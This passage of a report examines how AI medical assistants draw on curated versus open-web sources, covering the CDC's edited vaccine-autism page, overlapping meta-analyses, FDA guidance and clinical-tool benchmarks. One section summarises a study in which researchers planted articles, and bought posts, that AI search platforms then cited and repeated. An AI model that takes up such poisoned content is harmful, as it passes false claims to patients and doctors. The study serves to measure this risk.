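Readers in the experiment could respond to the new text by trusting the CDC less, but a list of approved websites stays the same until someone changes it. Suppose an operator added the CDC's site to its list in 2024, after checking that the agency's vaccine pages matched the research. On 20 November 2025, the search step would retrieve the new text from the same address. Because most models readily adopt claims from a "verified" source, many assistants would probably tell parents that a link remains possible, and they would cite the CDC page accurately.

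Another assistant might give the opposite answer from the same page if its search returned only the passage with the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", without the note explaining why the heading is still there.

Ordinary security measures such as passwords and digital signatures would not have helped. They can stop an outsider from altering a page or show that someone has done so, but this text came from the people in charge of the agency.

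Removing the whole agency from the list would also have been crude. CBS News found that other health agency pages on autism and vaccines had not changed by the following afternoon. But the operator couldn't assume that only one page would be affected. Kennedy had already replaced all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, and early in 2026 the agency overhauled its childhood vaccination schedule. An operator would have to judge each page separately and reassess it whenever it changed.

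### Shared research, separate control

According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the American Medical Association and similar bodies agreed with the CDC for decades because they all relied on the same research. The federal government funded much of that research. Counting each organisation as independent support would therefore overstate the evidence, and a serious flaw in the research could have misled them all.

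But Kennedy, who could change the CDC's page, had no power over the societies' publications, so the societies could look at the same studies and publish a different conclusion. Separate control protects against one person's decision to misreport shared evidence, though it gives little protection against an error in the evidence itself. An AI system can therefore usefully check an agency's page against a society's statement, even if both cite the same studies.

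The public seems open to such a check. In the Annenberg survey, 35% of respondents said they would follow the American Medical Association's advice if it disagreed with the CDC about a vaccine's safety, and 16% said they would follow the CDC's. The rest mostly chose neither or were unsure. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that some paediatricians have since begun to write their own guidance because they no longer feel able to send families to the CDC.

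A system limited to government sources would miss this dissent. On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as answering "only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) notes that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok helped in its development. Models from those two families were the least and the most deferential in the experiment on source notes, so the choice between them could affect how the chatbot responds when an official page is wrong.

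Official sources do not always support the people in power. The US government's America.gov chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim that he had won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering certain political questions, although it still rebutted some of his other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The reason is unclear, and the report mentions speculation that the administration had interfered. People who run a chatbot can change its answers without changing its sources, and in the case of America.gov, one administration controls both the chatbot and the sources.

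### No measurement of the effect on AI answers

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI answers about vaccines and autism before and after the CDC's edit. The closest evidence from before the edit is a February 2025 test of five chatbots, described in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*. The researchers asked each chatbot ten questions about vaccines and 40 about other health topics, but they were checking for inaccuracy in general.

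The closest evidence from after the edit is an informal test at the University of Pennsylvania. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, reports that ChatGPT still said the best available evidence shows that the measles vaccine does not cause autism, and cited the CDC's recommendation of two doses. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covers only one product and the vaccine with the strongest evidence. ChatGPT might have answered differently about the whooping cough vaccine, where the department's argument is more detailed. Gounder asked America.gov 37 health questions, but it did not exist before the edit, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

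A before-and-after comparison of live products is no longer possible unless someone saved answers from before 19 November 2025. Researchers could still give models the old and new versions of the page as retrieved documents, ask the same questions and count how many answers change. They could then add a medical society's statement and see whether the answers change back. This would measure how models use the page, but not how often real products retrieve it.

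### Planted content on the open web

Kennedy needed control of a federal department to change the CDC's page, but an outsider may need only an account on a public website to influence an AI system that searches the open web. Liu and colleagues, who had no special access to any AI system, tested this in April 2026 by publishing articles about harmless subjects, with distinctive details that had never appeared before. Every day for a week, they asked ten AI search platforms about these subjects.

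Eight of the ten platforms cited the articles about an invented concept within seven days. The researchers also tried an invented product and an opinion on an already widely discussed subject. The percentages below count a platform's answers only from the day it first cited an article.

| Subject of the articles | Platforms that cited them | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
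|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Widely discussed subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The result for the invented concept is close to a worst case, because a search for it could find only the planted articles. On a widely discussed subject, planted articles have to compete with everything already online. Liu and colleagues caution that the subjects also differed in other ways, so existing coverage may not explain the whole difference. Still, answers about autism and vaccines are probably much harder to influence than answers about a newly named drug or a very rare disease.

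The table also shows that citation counts alone overstate the influence of planted content. Platforms cited the articles about the invented product in more than a third of answers but repeated their details in fewer than one in 20.

Deleting false pages may not stop their influence at once. The researchers removed all their articles after 11 days, but one platform kept citing those about the invented concept on each of the next four days. Some companies sell this kind of influence. The researchers paid one a small fee, and one platform cited the resulting posts, with their planted details, within an hour. This single purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed.

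### Rare large failures and frequent small ones

An outsider usually needs write access to a curated collection, or to one of its sources, to tamper with it, and that is much harder to get than an account on a public website. But a successful change can affect every answer that depends on that source.

Suppose people ask AI systems a million questions a year about some treatment. In one arrangement, all the systems use a single curated source. Each year there is a 1% chance that someone alters it, and the change then corrupts every answer for six months. In the other arrangement, the systems search the open web. Someone plants false pages every year, and these corrupt 1% of answers for six months. These figures are invented, but they make the trade-off clear:

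- With the curated source, 99 years out of 100 pass without a corrupted answer, and the remaining year brings 500,000.
- With open search, every year brings 5,000.

The long-run average is 5,000 a year in both cases. A second opinion is far more useful with open search, provided that planted pages reach different systems independently. A patient who gets a corrupted answer from one assistant would get a sound one from another 99% of the time, whereas with the altered curated source the second assistant would always repeat the error.

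Errors from the open web may not be independent either, since eight platforms cited the same invented concept. Either arrangement could also do better on average, depending on the assumptions. The risk might be far below 1% a year for a well-guarded source, but much higher for an agency under hostile political control.

A large failure may be easier to notice than a small one. Journalists reported the CDC's edit within a day because the page was famous and the claim was notorious. A small change to a drug dose in a licensed reference work might go unnoticed for months.

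People noticed the change to the CDC's page promptly, but the old text was still missing more than five months later. Search platforms can block a planted page once they know about it. An operator can stop using the new version of an official page or add a source that disputes it, but only the agency can correct the page itself.

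## Redundant reviews and false confirmation

Medical reviews of the same question mostly pool the same trials, so 20 reviews can contain little more evidence than the best one. Medicine has more than enough reviews for an operator to have an AI system read many of them, so that the sound ones outweigh one that is mistaken or altered, but the shared trials limit the benefit.

### Why so many reviews cover the same questions

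In *The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* (2016), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis documented the growth in published reviews. Between 1991 and 2014, the number of systematic reviews added each year to PubMed, the main index of medical papers, grew by 2,728%. The number of meta-analyses added each year grew by 2,635%, while the number of all papers added grew by only 153%. Systematic reviews' share of new papers therefore rose about 11-fold.

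Researchers published 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for depression between 2007 and 2014. Ioannidis writes that drug company employees or authors with industry ties often produced them, and that the results tended to suit the sponsors. A count of the favourable meta-analyses would therefore include some of the manufacturers' own publications.

Page and Moher (2016) largely agree in their reply in the same journal, *Mass production of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*. They point to Ioannidis's example of 21 meta-analyses in seven years on statins for atrial fibrillation in heart surgery, some with practically identical results. They blame incentives, since researchers need publications to advance their careers, editors know that reviews attract citations, and companies can use a favourable meta-analysis as marketing. In Retraction Watch's *We have an epidemic of deeply flawed meta-analyses,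 says John Ioannidis*, Ioannidis adds that companies used to rely on talks by prestigious academics, then tried to influence trials, and turned to meta-analyses once doctors came to trust those most.

A reader of that interview objected that the growth may simply mean the method is useful. The totals alone aren't enough to settle this, and Page and Moher accept that health authorities need summaries of a growing and often contradictory literature. The number of reviews on single questions is stronger evidence of waste.

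TranSpread's *A New Tool to Spot Duplicative Reviews* (2026) cites an estimate that systematic reviews in PubMed rose from 1,432 for 2000 to 29,073 for 2019. Reviews of animal experiments rose from 5 in 2007 to 305 in 2022, according to *Quality, topics, and demographic trends of animal systematic reviews*. Cochrane's output, however, has declined since 2016, according to Sharifan's *Analysis of Cochrane systematic reviews* (2024).

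AI tools now make reviews quicker to produce. This risks more redundancy and overlap, according to Bastounis, Lagojda and Sheppard (2026) in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure*. They also note that there is little evidence on how reviewers who disclose AI use apply the tools. Published tests of language models for systematic reviews report good performance but rarely include safeguards that outsiders can verify, according to *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026). In *Review Articles, Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure*, Nazarovets and Suchikova (2026) report that the preprint server arXiv began to screen computer science reviews more strictly after a surge of low-quality AI-generated ones.

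Nobody appears to have measured how much AI-written medical reviews overlap. They could share omissions as well as trials, because teams that use the same model to screen studies may all miss the same ones.

### The corrected covered area

Researchers measure overlap with the *corrected covered area*. They draw up a table with a row for every study and a column for every review, and mark which reviews include which studies. If the table has *N* marks, *r* studies and *c* reviews, then

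corrected covered area = (*N* − *r*) / (*rc* − *r*).

A study is in the table only if it has at least one mark, so the formula subtracts *r* from both the marks and the cells. The result is the share of all possible repeats that occur. It is 0% if no two reviews share a study and 100% if every review includes every study.

Ballena-Caicedo, Zuzunaga-Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Probiotics in Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, calculated it for 18 reviews published between 2020 and 2025. All 18 asked whether probiotics, which are preparations of live microbes, help people with a common disorder that causes abdominal pain and irregular bowel habits. The reviews cited 614 trials in all, but only 202 different ones:

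(614 − 202) / (202 × 18 − 202) = 412 / 3,434 = 12.0%.

By the usual cut-offs, overlap is slight below 5%, moderate from 5% to 10%, high from 10% to 15% and very high above that, so 12% is high. It means that the average trial appears in about three of the 18 reviews, or two beyond the first, out of a possible 17. Repeats make up a much larger share of the citations, at 412 of 614, or 67%. The two percentages are easy to confuse. *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews* (Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues, 2025) describes the corrected covered area as the proportion of entries that are duplicates, which would be 67% here rather than 12%.

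Some of the probiotics reviews overlap far more than the average suggests. Three of them, all from 2023, share most of their trials. One pair shares 57 of 78 trials, another 57 of 87 and the third 58 of 93. If one of the shared trials were fabricated, as in the cases described earlier, it could distort all three reviews.

### How a low average can hide heavy overlap

Kurmanalina, Tankibayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions for bleaching-induced tooth sensitivity*, examined 18 reviews of ways to prevent the pain that tooth whitening can cause. They calculated a corrected covered area of 5.1% for all 18 reviews together, barely above the limit for slight overlap, and then calculated it separately for the reviews of each main type of treatment.

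| Treatment | Reviews (*c*) | Citations (*N*) | Different studies (*r*) | Corrected covered area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All treatments | 18 | 170 | 91 | 5.1% |
| Laser therapy | 4 | 27 | 12 | 41.7% |
| Painkillers and anti-inflammatory drugs | 6 | 51 | 18 | 36.7% |
| Potassium nitrate and fluoride | 3 | 40 | 32 | 12.5% |

The overall figure is low because most cells in the full table could never have contained a mark. Someone who reviews painkillers, for example, has no reason to include a trial of lasers. But a dentist who asks an AI system about lasers will get an answer from the laser reviews, where the overlap is about eight times the overall figure.

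All six reviews of painkillers concluded that the drugs make no worthwhile difference. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on 18 trials, not six separate investigations. Kurmanalina and colleagues also caution against treating agreement within these groups as fully independent replication.

The measure also depends on how researchers build the table. They have to decide whether to include reviews outside the main question, whether to count several papers about one trial once or several times, and how to handle trials that appeared after a review was finished. Bracchiglione and colleagues tried 16 combinations of these choices on seven overviews, which are papers that summarise systematic reviews, and got overall results ranging from 1.2% to 13.5%. They also point out that the cut-offs for slight, moderate and high overlap are arbitrary.

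Another limitation is that the formula gives every trial the same weight. Two reviews could share only one trial in ten and still get nearly the same result if that trial is as dominant as POISE was in the research on beta-blockers.

### Counting the same trials more than once

An AI system that retrieves several overlapping reviews may treat them as separate confirmation and so overstate the evidence. Suppose two reviews each average 60 equally precise trials and share 45 of them. The chance errors in their results then have a correlation of 45/60, or 0.75, so by the earlier formula the two reviews are worth only about 1.14 independent opinions. Pooling the 75 different trials, with each counted once, would do better, giving 1.25 times as much information as one review.

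Treating overlapping reviews as independent makes their combined estimate look more precise than it is. Three of the probiotics reviews estimated the risk that symptoms would persist with probiotics compared with a control treatment, usually a placebo. They found relative risks of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.87), 0.79 (0.68 to 0.91) and 0.79 (0.70 to 0.89), from 32, 21 and 23 trials. Pooling the three results as if they were independent gives 0.79, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.84. If the two smaller reviews contained no trials that the largest one lacked, they would add no new patients, and the correct interval would still be 0.71 to 0.87. The pooled interval is about a third narrower than that.

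A chatbot will rarely do this calculation, but it can make the same mistake by writing that "several meta-analyses confirm" a benefit. It can also repeat the mistake from an overview. Of 193 overviews that Bracchiglione and colleagues examined, 44% did not address overlap.

Experiments suggest that language models are prone to this error. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and about nine web passages on each. In one test, four models read passages that all opposed their initial answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single document. The paraphrases were more persuasive. They changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 68% for the different documents.

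When the models changed their answer, they did so after fewer different documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). The averages exclude questions on which a model never changed its answer, and those questions differed between the two conditions, so the comparison doesn't show that a different document is always more persuasive.

Asking a model which source mattered most does not solve the problem. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its decision the most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of questions.

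Repetition can outweigh a source's authority. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting claims about invented people, places and products. The models generally preferred claims attributed to governments or newspapers over claims from individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. A retrieval system could therefore give too much weight to a weak review that many websites have copied, even when it has found a better one. In the study, additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

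Repetition seems to matter less when the sources agree. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) asked small models about fictional events, so the models had to rely on the supplied documents. Every document supported the correct answer. Extra copies and paraphrases did not significantly improve accuracy, but documents of different kinds, such as a news report and a blog post, raised it by 17% to 47%.

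This is a reason to keep some documents that repeat a known fact, because a second version may be easier for the model to understand. But the finding concerns how well a model extracts information, not whether the information is true. If all the documents had contained the same error, the varied set might have helped the models repeat it more reliably. None of the three experiments used systematic reviews, so their percentages do not apply directly to clinical assistants.

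### When reviewers analyse the same trials differently

Reviewers who analyze mostly the same trials can still disagree, because they decide which patients and outcomes to include, how to treat outlying results and which statistical model to use. In one of the probiotics reviews, the effect on abdominal pain remained when the reviewers counted only trials at low risk of bias, but in another the same restriction made the effect statistically non-significant. A third team got a significant result only after removing one influential trial.

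Ballena-Caicedo and colleagues conclude that such choices, rather than different trials, probably explain why the reviews disagree. They inferred this from the overlap and did not rerun the analyses. Even in the most similar pair, at least 21 trials appeared in only one of the two reviews, so different trials may explain part of the disagreement.

An AI system that finds one favourable and one unfavourable review can easily report that "studies conflict". A doctor would then assume that some trials found a benefit and others did not, and might wait for another trial to settle the matter. But if the reviewers analysed mostly the same trials, another trial may not end the disagreement, because they could analyse that one differently too. The system would help the doctor more by explaining that the benefit depends on, for example, whether reviewers include trials at high risk of bias.

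Guidelines can differ for similar reasons. On probiotics for this bowel disorder, the American College of Gastroenterology suggests not using them for overall symptoms, while the British Society of Gastroenterology says patients can try them briefly and stop if they do not help. Both positions are compatible with a small, uncertain benefit and little risk. An assistant that presented them as opposite findings would overstate the disagreement.

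When reviews disagree, readers can also choose the one they like. Puljak and Lund (2023), in *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews*, warn that people may do this unconsciously as well as deliberately. They cite a survey in which methodologists and clinicians saw four overlapping reviews with conflicting results and preferred to use only those of high quality. That is a good rule when such reviews exist, but it would exclude all 27 of the probiotic reviews that Ballena-Caicedo and colleagues assessed, because they rated nine as low in quality and 18 as critically low.

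### When a second review is worth having

Some repeated reviews are useful replications. Influential organisations, including the World Health Organization and the World Bank, recommended regular deworming for children in areas where worms are common. A Cochrane review then found no important effect on key outcomes, and many people disputed it. *When and how to replicate systematic reviews* recounts that a second, independent review for the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews social policy, confirmed the result. This made it less likely that the result came from a mistake by the first team.

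Researchers have not agreed on when repeating a review stops being useful. Puljak and Lund quote Moher's 2013 rule of thumb that two or three similar reviews are reasonable and four or more are too many. They think researchers should repeat a completed review only if its methods were inadequate, and otherwise update it. That standard could justify another review of probiotics, since all the existing ones have serious weaknesses. Ballena-Caicedo and colleagues instead want to pause such reviews until there are better trials. A more careful review could correct the earlier reviewers' mistakes, but it would still rely on weak trials.

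Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of whether repeating a review changes its answer, reported in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*. They selected ten reviews of health treatments. Two information specialists reran the literature searches, and two experienced reviewers separately screened the full articles, extracted the data and recalculated one meta-analysis from each review. At first, none of the four knew the original results.

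The number of records found differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 of 43 searches for one specialist and 21 for the other. Eight of the ten meta-analyses also differed by more than 10% in their estimate or in the width of its confidence interval. Five still did after the team compared its work with the original and corrected its own errors.

Few of these differences would have changed a conclusion. Hamilton and colleagues called a difference meaningful if the effect changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance. They found a meaningful difference in one of the ten blinded replications, where the replicators had wrongly excluded a study because they lacked a detail about the eligibility rules. They found none in the corrected replications. However, when the researchers changed how they handled uncertain data in two of the analyses, both results differed meaningfully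 from the original.

With only ten reviews, even finding zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. The sample also probably favoured reviews that are easy to repeat, because Hamilton and colleagues chose them from 300 using criteria that included full search strategies and no more than ten studies in the meta-analysis. Other checks have been less reassuring. Hamilton and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ford and colleagues, which repeated 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome and found that four gained or lost statistical significance. *Assessment of Redundant Meta-Analyses on Catheter Ablation of Atrial Fibrillation* describes how Milton Packer checked 14 meta-analyses on a heart procedure and found numerous errors in how their authors had taken data from the trials.

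Hamilton and colleagues gave the replicators the original question, the eligibility rules and every article the first team had included or listed as excluded. They therefore tested whether a second team can process the same evidence in the same way, not whether separate reviews are independent. If a second team usually can, a careful first review is fairly trustworthy as a summary of its trials, and a second review adds little.

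### What overlap means for curation

An operator who keeps one careful, current review of a question and drops ten weaker ones that pool the same trials loses little evidence, and the assistant can no longer mistake those ten for confirmation. This is a reason to curate reviews rather than retrieve more of them. It becomes a stronger reason as AI makes reviews easier to write, because an open search will find more of them and a model may be influenced by their number.

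The argument against keeping only one review is that whoever selects it also selects its methods. If the laser reviews or the probiotics reviews disagree and the operator keeps only one, doctors will see one confident answer and no sign that another reasonable team reached a different one. A second review is also the most practical way to discover that the first team misread its data.

Page and Moher's proposed remedy for redundancy carries the same risk. They favour living systematic reviews, in which a research community keeps one review up to date on a public website instead of publishing a series of competing papers. This would reduce waste and could bring new evidence to readers sooner, but it might also leave no competing review to reveal an error.

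For disputed questions, an operator could keep two reviews by teams that made different choices, along with the list of trials behind each. The assistant could then report how many different trials support an answer, and whether the reviewers disagree about the trials or about how to analyse them. Software cannot yet do all of this reliably. Existing checklists assess a review's quality but not whether it duplicates another, and the tool that TranSpread describes for comparing pairs of reviews was still being planned in April 2026.

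## What curation gives to oversight, and how to limit its risk

Curation reduces repetitive reviews and gives the people who supervise an AI system something definite to inspect. The case for it has four premises: people can check an answer against a named text, someone is accountable for that text, operators can track its versions, and one correction reaches every system that uses it. All four are partly true, but they don't ensure that the text is correct.

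### The case for curation, premise by premise

An assistant that may use only known documents is easier to check, because a doctor, hospital or regulator can open the cited passage and see whether it supports the answer. In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu (2026) proposes a model that would use only passages from a curated collection that records where each one came from. A tamper-evident log would keep the question, the passages and the steps to the answer, so investigators could reconstruct how a harmful recommendation arose. Alu has not built or tested a prototype.

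This kind of check catches answers that misreport their source, but not sources that are themselves wrong, such as the 2009 European guideline on beta-blockers. Citations may also discourage scrutiny. Alu describes an evaluation of OpenEvidence in which doctors said that references to official guidelines increased their confidence. That is useful if they read the references, but dangerous if the link alone reassures them.

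A guideline also has an issuing body that critics can address, which hundreds of unsigned web pages lack. When the evidence for beta-blockers collapsed, researchers knew which society had to change its advice, and it eventually did.

But a body can be responsible for a text without having to answer to the people it affects. The European panel's discussions stayed secret. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. openly took responsibility for the CDC's new page on vaccines and autism, yet the medical societies that objected had no power to restore the old one. Responsibility also becomes less clear once a text is part of a product. If a panel makes a mistake in a text that a publisher then licenses and an operator loads, each of them can blame another.

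A curated collection lets an operator record which edition was in use on any date and find every answer that drew on a withdrawn recommendation, which is impossible for advice a model absorbed in training. Supplying the right edition does not ensure a complete answer, though, since the models tested on ChronoEvo often left out part of a revision even when given the new text.

Multiple versions of a paper can also cause confusion. In October 2026, the *Annals of Internal Medicine* retracted a paper on a trial of long COVID treatments because it omitted the dose of metformin, one of the drugs. The journal published a new version the same day, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts, republishes paper on Long COVID treatment trial* (2026). Software that matches papers by title could easily keep the wrong version or discard both.

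Being able to correct every system at once is probably the most useful benefit in practice, because so many clinicians use these products. But errors spread in the same way, and a correction starts only when someone notices the error and decides to act. The correction also does not reach clinicians who have already acted on the old answer, unless the operator keeps a log and notifies them.

### The FDA's guidance on recognised sources and reviewable reasoning

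In the United States, software that helps clinicians make decisions can count as a medical device, which puts it under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information, such as patient records, published studies and guidelines.
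- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria, but it is not legally binding. The agency issued it on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The exemption covers only software for professionals, not for patients or caregivers.

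The FDA's treatment of some medical software depends partly on whether the software uses "well-understood and accepted sources", which reflect knowledge that the medical or scientific community widely accepts and that evidence supports. Examples include peer-reviewed papers, clinical guidelines, consensus documents, textbooks, and reference information from government agencies and professional organisations. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that drafts a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings and clinical guidelines. It would enforce them if the software used information that nobody could verify as coming from accepted sources.

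So that doctors can review the reasoning, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies. Doctors should be able to identify the underlying sources, such as a guideline with its date or version. A footnote adds that developers should keep this information up to date. The agency also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, so it does not exempt software for urgent decisions, where a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice.

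These recommendations would make many answers easier to trace. They also give competing developers another reason to choose the same guidelines, because a well-known guideline is the easiest source to defend to a regulator. None of the four criteria covers how many other products depend on a source.

A recognised source can also be wrong, as the European beta-blocker guideline was. Some of the most important evidence against that guideline was a university's report on research misconduct, which does not clearly fit any of the FDA's examples of accepted sources. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency does not address tools that rely on emerging evidence. A developer who wanted to warn doctors early might therefore face more legal uncertainty than one who repeated the guideline.

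The guidance leaves room for disagreement between sources. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. When respected panels disagree, as they do about aspirin, that condition is hard to argue for, so a cautious developer would show the doctor more than one option.

### Whether curated tools answer better

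Better oversight would not justify using curated tools if they gave worse answers. Two 2026 studies compared these tools with general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions.

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, *Nature Medicine*, 12 June) compares OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 500 items from HealthBench (a set of health conversations that OpenAI developed), and 100 queries that NYU Langone clinicians had sent to the hospital's own version of GPT.

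The general models won all three. On the exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, and the other two general models also beat both clinical tools, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. These are the results of the other two parts:

| System | HealthBench score | Physicians' average rating, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
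| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The HealthBench results deserve the least weight. OpenAI developed the benchmark and also makes the model that scored highest. The three general models also graded the answers, including their own. Both the exam questions and HealthBench are public, so any of the models could have been trained on them. The study's first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), had only these two tests, used older models and included no physicians' ratings. The researchers added the clinicians' queries after a referee objected, and now regard them as their main evidence.

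That part was better designed, because the queries had never been public and three of 12 physicians rated each answer without knowing which system had written it. All 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Google's AI Overviews, which anyone can see above ordinary search results, averaged 3.27, about the same as the clinical tools.

The differences were modest, however, and the systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented claims. OpenEvidence scored worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84, which Vishwanath interprets as a sign of poor communication, not poor knowledge. But in optional notes on low-scoring answers, the physicians recorded 12 omissions of safety-critical information by OpenEvidence and two to four by each general model, which suggests some problems of substance as well.

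UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries. A refusal may be right when a curated collection has nothing on a subject, but the doctor then has to look elsewhere, perhaps in a less reliable source.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found OpenEvidence ahead of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Its benchmark, Real-POCQi, consists of 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. For questions in their own specialty, 149 practising physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers and chose the better one or called a tie. The study did not include UpToDate.

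The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of +24.7 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8), Claude and Gemini were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1. OpenEvidence's biggest lead, 38.8 points, was in source quality.

These figures don't show how often any system was wrong, because a physician can prefer one of two answers when both are correct or both are wrong. Ties were also common. Physicians rated neither Gemini nor Claude more accurate in about 45% of comparisons between the two. Every system did better when its answers were longer than its competitor's, and GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer. OpenEvidence was ahead on accuracy whether its answers were longer or shorter.

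### Who ran the tests and why they disagree

The Real-POCQi paper has no authors who work for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, helped to plan the data collection, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. The researchers fixed their statistical plan in advance and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. But only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians whom the company emailed completed the survey. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's own users preferred it by 34 points, and physicians without an account preferred it by 23.

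The *Nature Medicine* study has its own dispute over conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of hiding one. According to Spichak, the company says the researchers had asked for access to its software for an in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests as the rules required. UpToDate's publisher criticised the study's sample as small and impossible to reproduce.

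Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different results. Doctors may ask a general chatbot different questions than they ask a clinical reference tool. Each study took its queries from one kind of product, and that kind of product won. The NYU researchers had physicians score each answer separately against a rubric, while Feng and colleagues matched specialists to questions and asked them to compare two answers side by side.

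The origin of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also tested 187 HealthBench questions and OpenEvidence still led by 14 points on accuracy. AI graders aren't an obvious explanation either. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the answers, the models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best. More plausible explanations include the use of rubrics and changes to the products between the two studies. The NYU researchers typed their questions into OpenEvidence's website, most recently in February 2026, while Feng and colleagues used a direct software connection to the June version.

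Both results are already somewhat dated. In September, OpenEvidence released three new models for clinicians and announced that another model, Darwin, had scored 100% on the MedQA exam questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

More importantly, neither study isolates the effect of curation. The general models could search the web in both studies, and the products also differ in their underlying models, instructions and layout. To measure the effect of curation, researchers would have to give one model the same questions twice, once with a curated collection and once with the open web. Six systems answered the same 100 queries in the NYU study, so researchers could also use the existing data to calculate how often the systems fail on the same question, which would be more useful for understanding correlated failure than another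 ranking.

The two studies give no strong reason to accept or reject curated tools on quality alone. According to researchers Spichak interviewed, there is also no good evidence that either kind of product improves patients' health.

### When one better source beats several worse ones

Suppose a carefully curated source is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no questions, while less careful sources are each wrong on 5%, independently of one another. Suppose also that every AI system reports its source faithfully. The error rates are invented for illustration.

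Across a million questions, five systems that share the better source give 100,000 wrong answers in total, compared with 250,000 if each uses a separate source. But a majority of the five is wrong on 2% of questions with the shared source, compared with 0.12% with separate sources. All five are wrong on 2% of questions with the shared source and 0.00003% with separate sources.

A doctor who asks one system is therefore better off with the shared source, and a doctor who compares several is better off with separate ones. The calculation for two systems shows how much depends on what doctors do:

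| Sources of the two systems | Both wrong | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the 2% source | 2% | 0% |
| Two separate 5% sources | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| The 2% source and one 5% source | 0.1% | 6.8% |

Suppose some doctors always ask both systems and settle every disagreement correctly, while the rest ask only one. The two separate 5% sources then produce fewer errors than the shared source only if at least 63% of doctors ask both. Even if every doctor asks both, separate sources do better only if doctors settle at least about 82% of the disagreements correctly, and few busy doctors are likely to manage that.

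The combination in the last row is more promising. A doctor can use the curated answer by default and look further when the other system disagrees. In those cases the curated source is right 72% of the time, so a doctor with no time to investigate can keep its answer and still be wrong on only 2% of questions. A doctor who does investigate can catch nearly all the errors.

All of this assumes independent errors. In the beta-factor model, once a common cause accounts for about 40% of the five separate sources' errors, a majority of the five is wrong as often as the single better source, and anyone who asks only one system is worse off. Guidelines that rely on the same trials could easily reach that level.

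### How long an error lasts

Error rates count mistakes at one moment, but the damage also depends on how long they last. A simple estimate is

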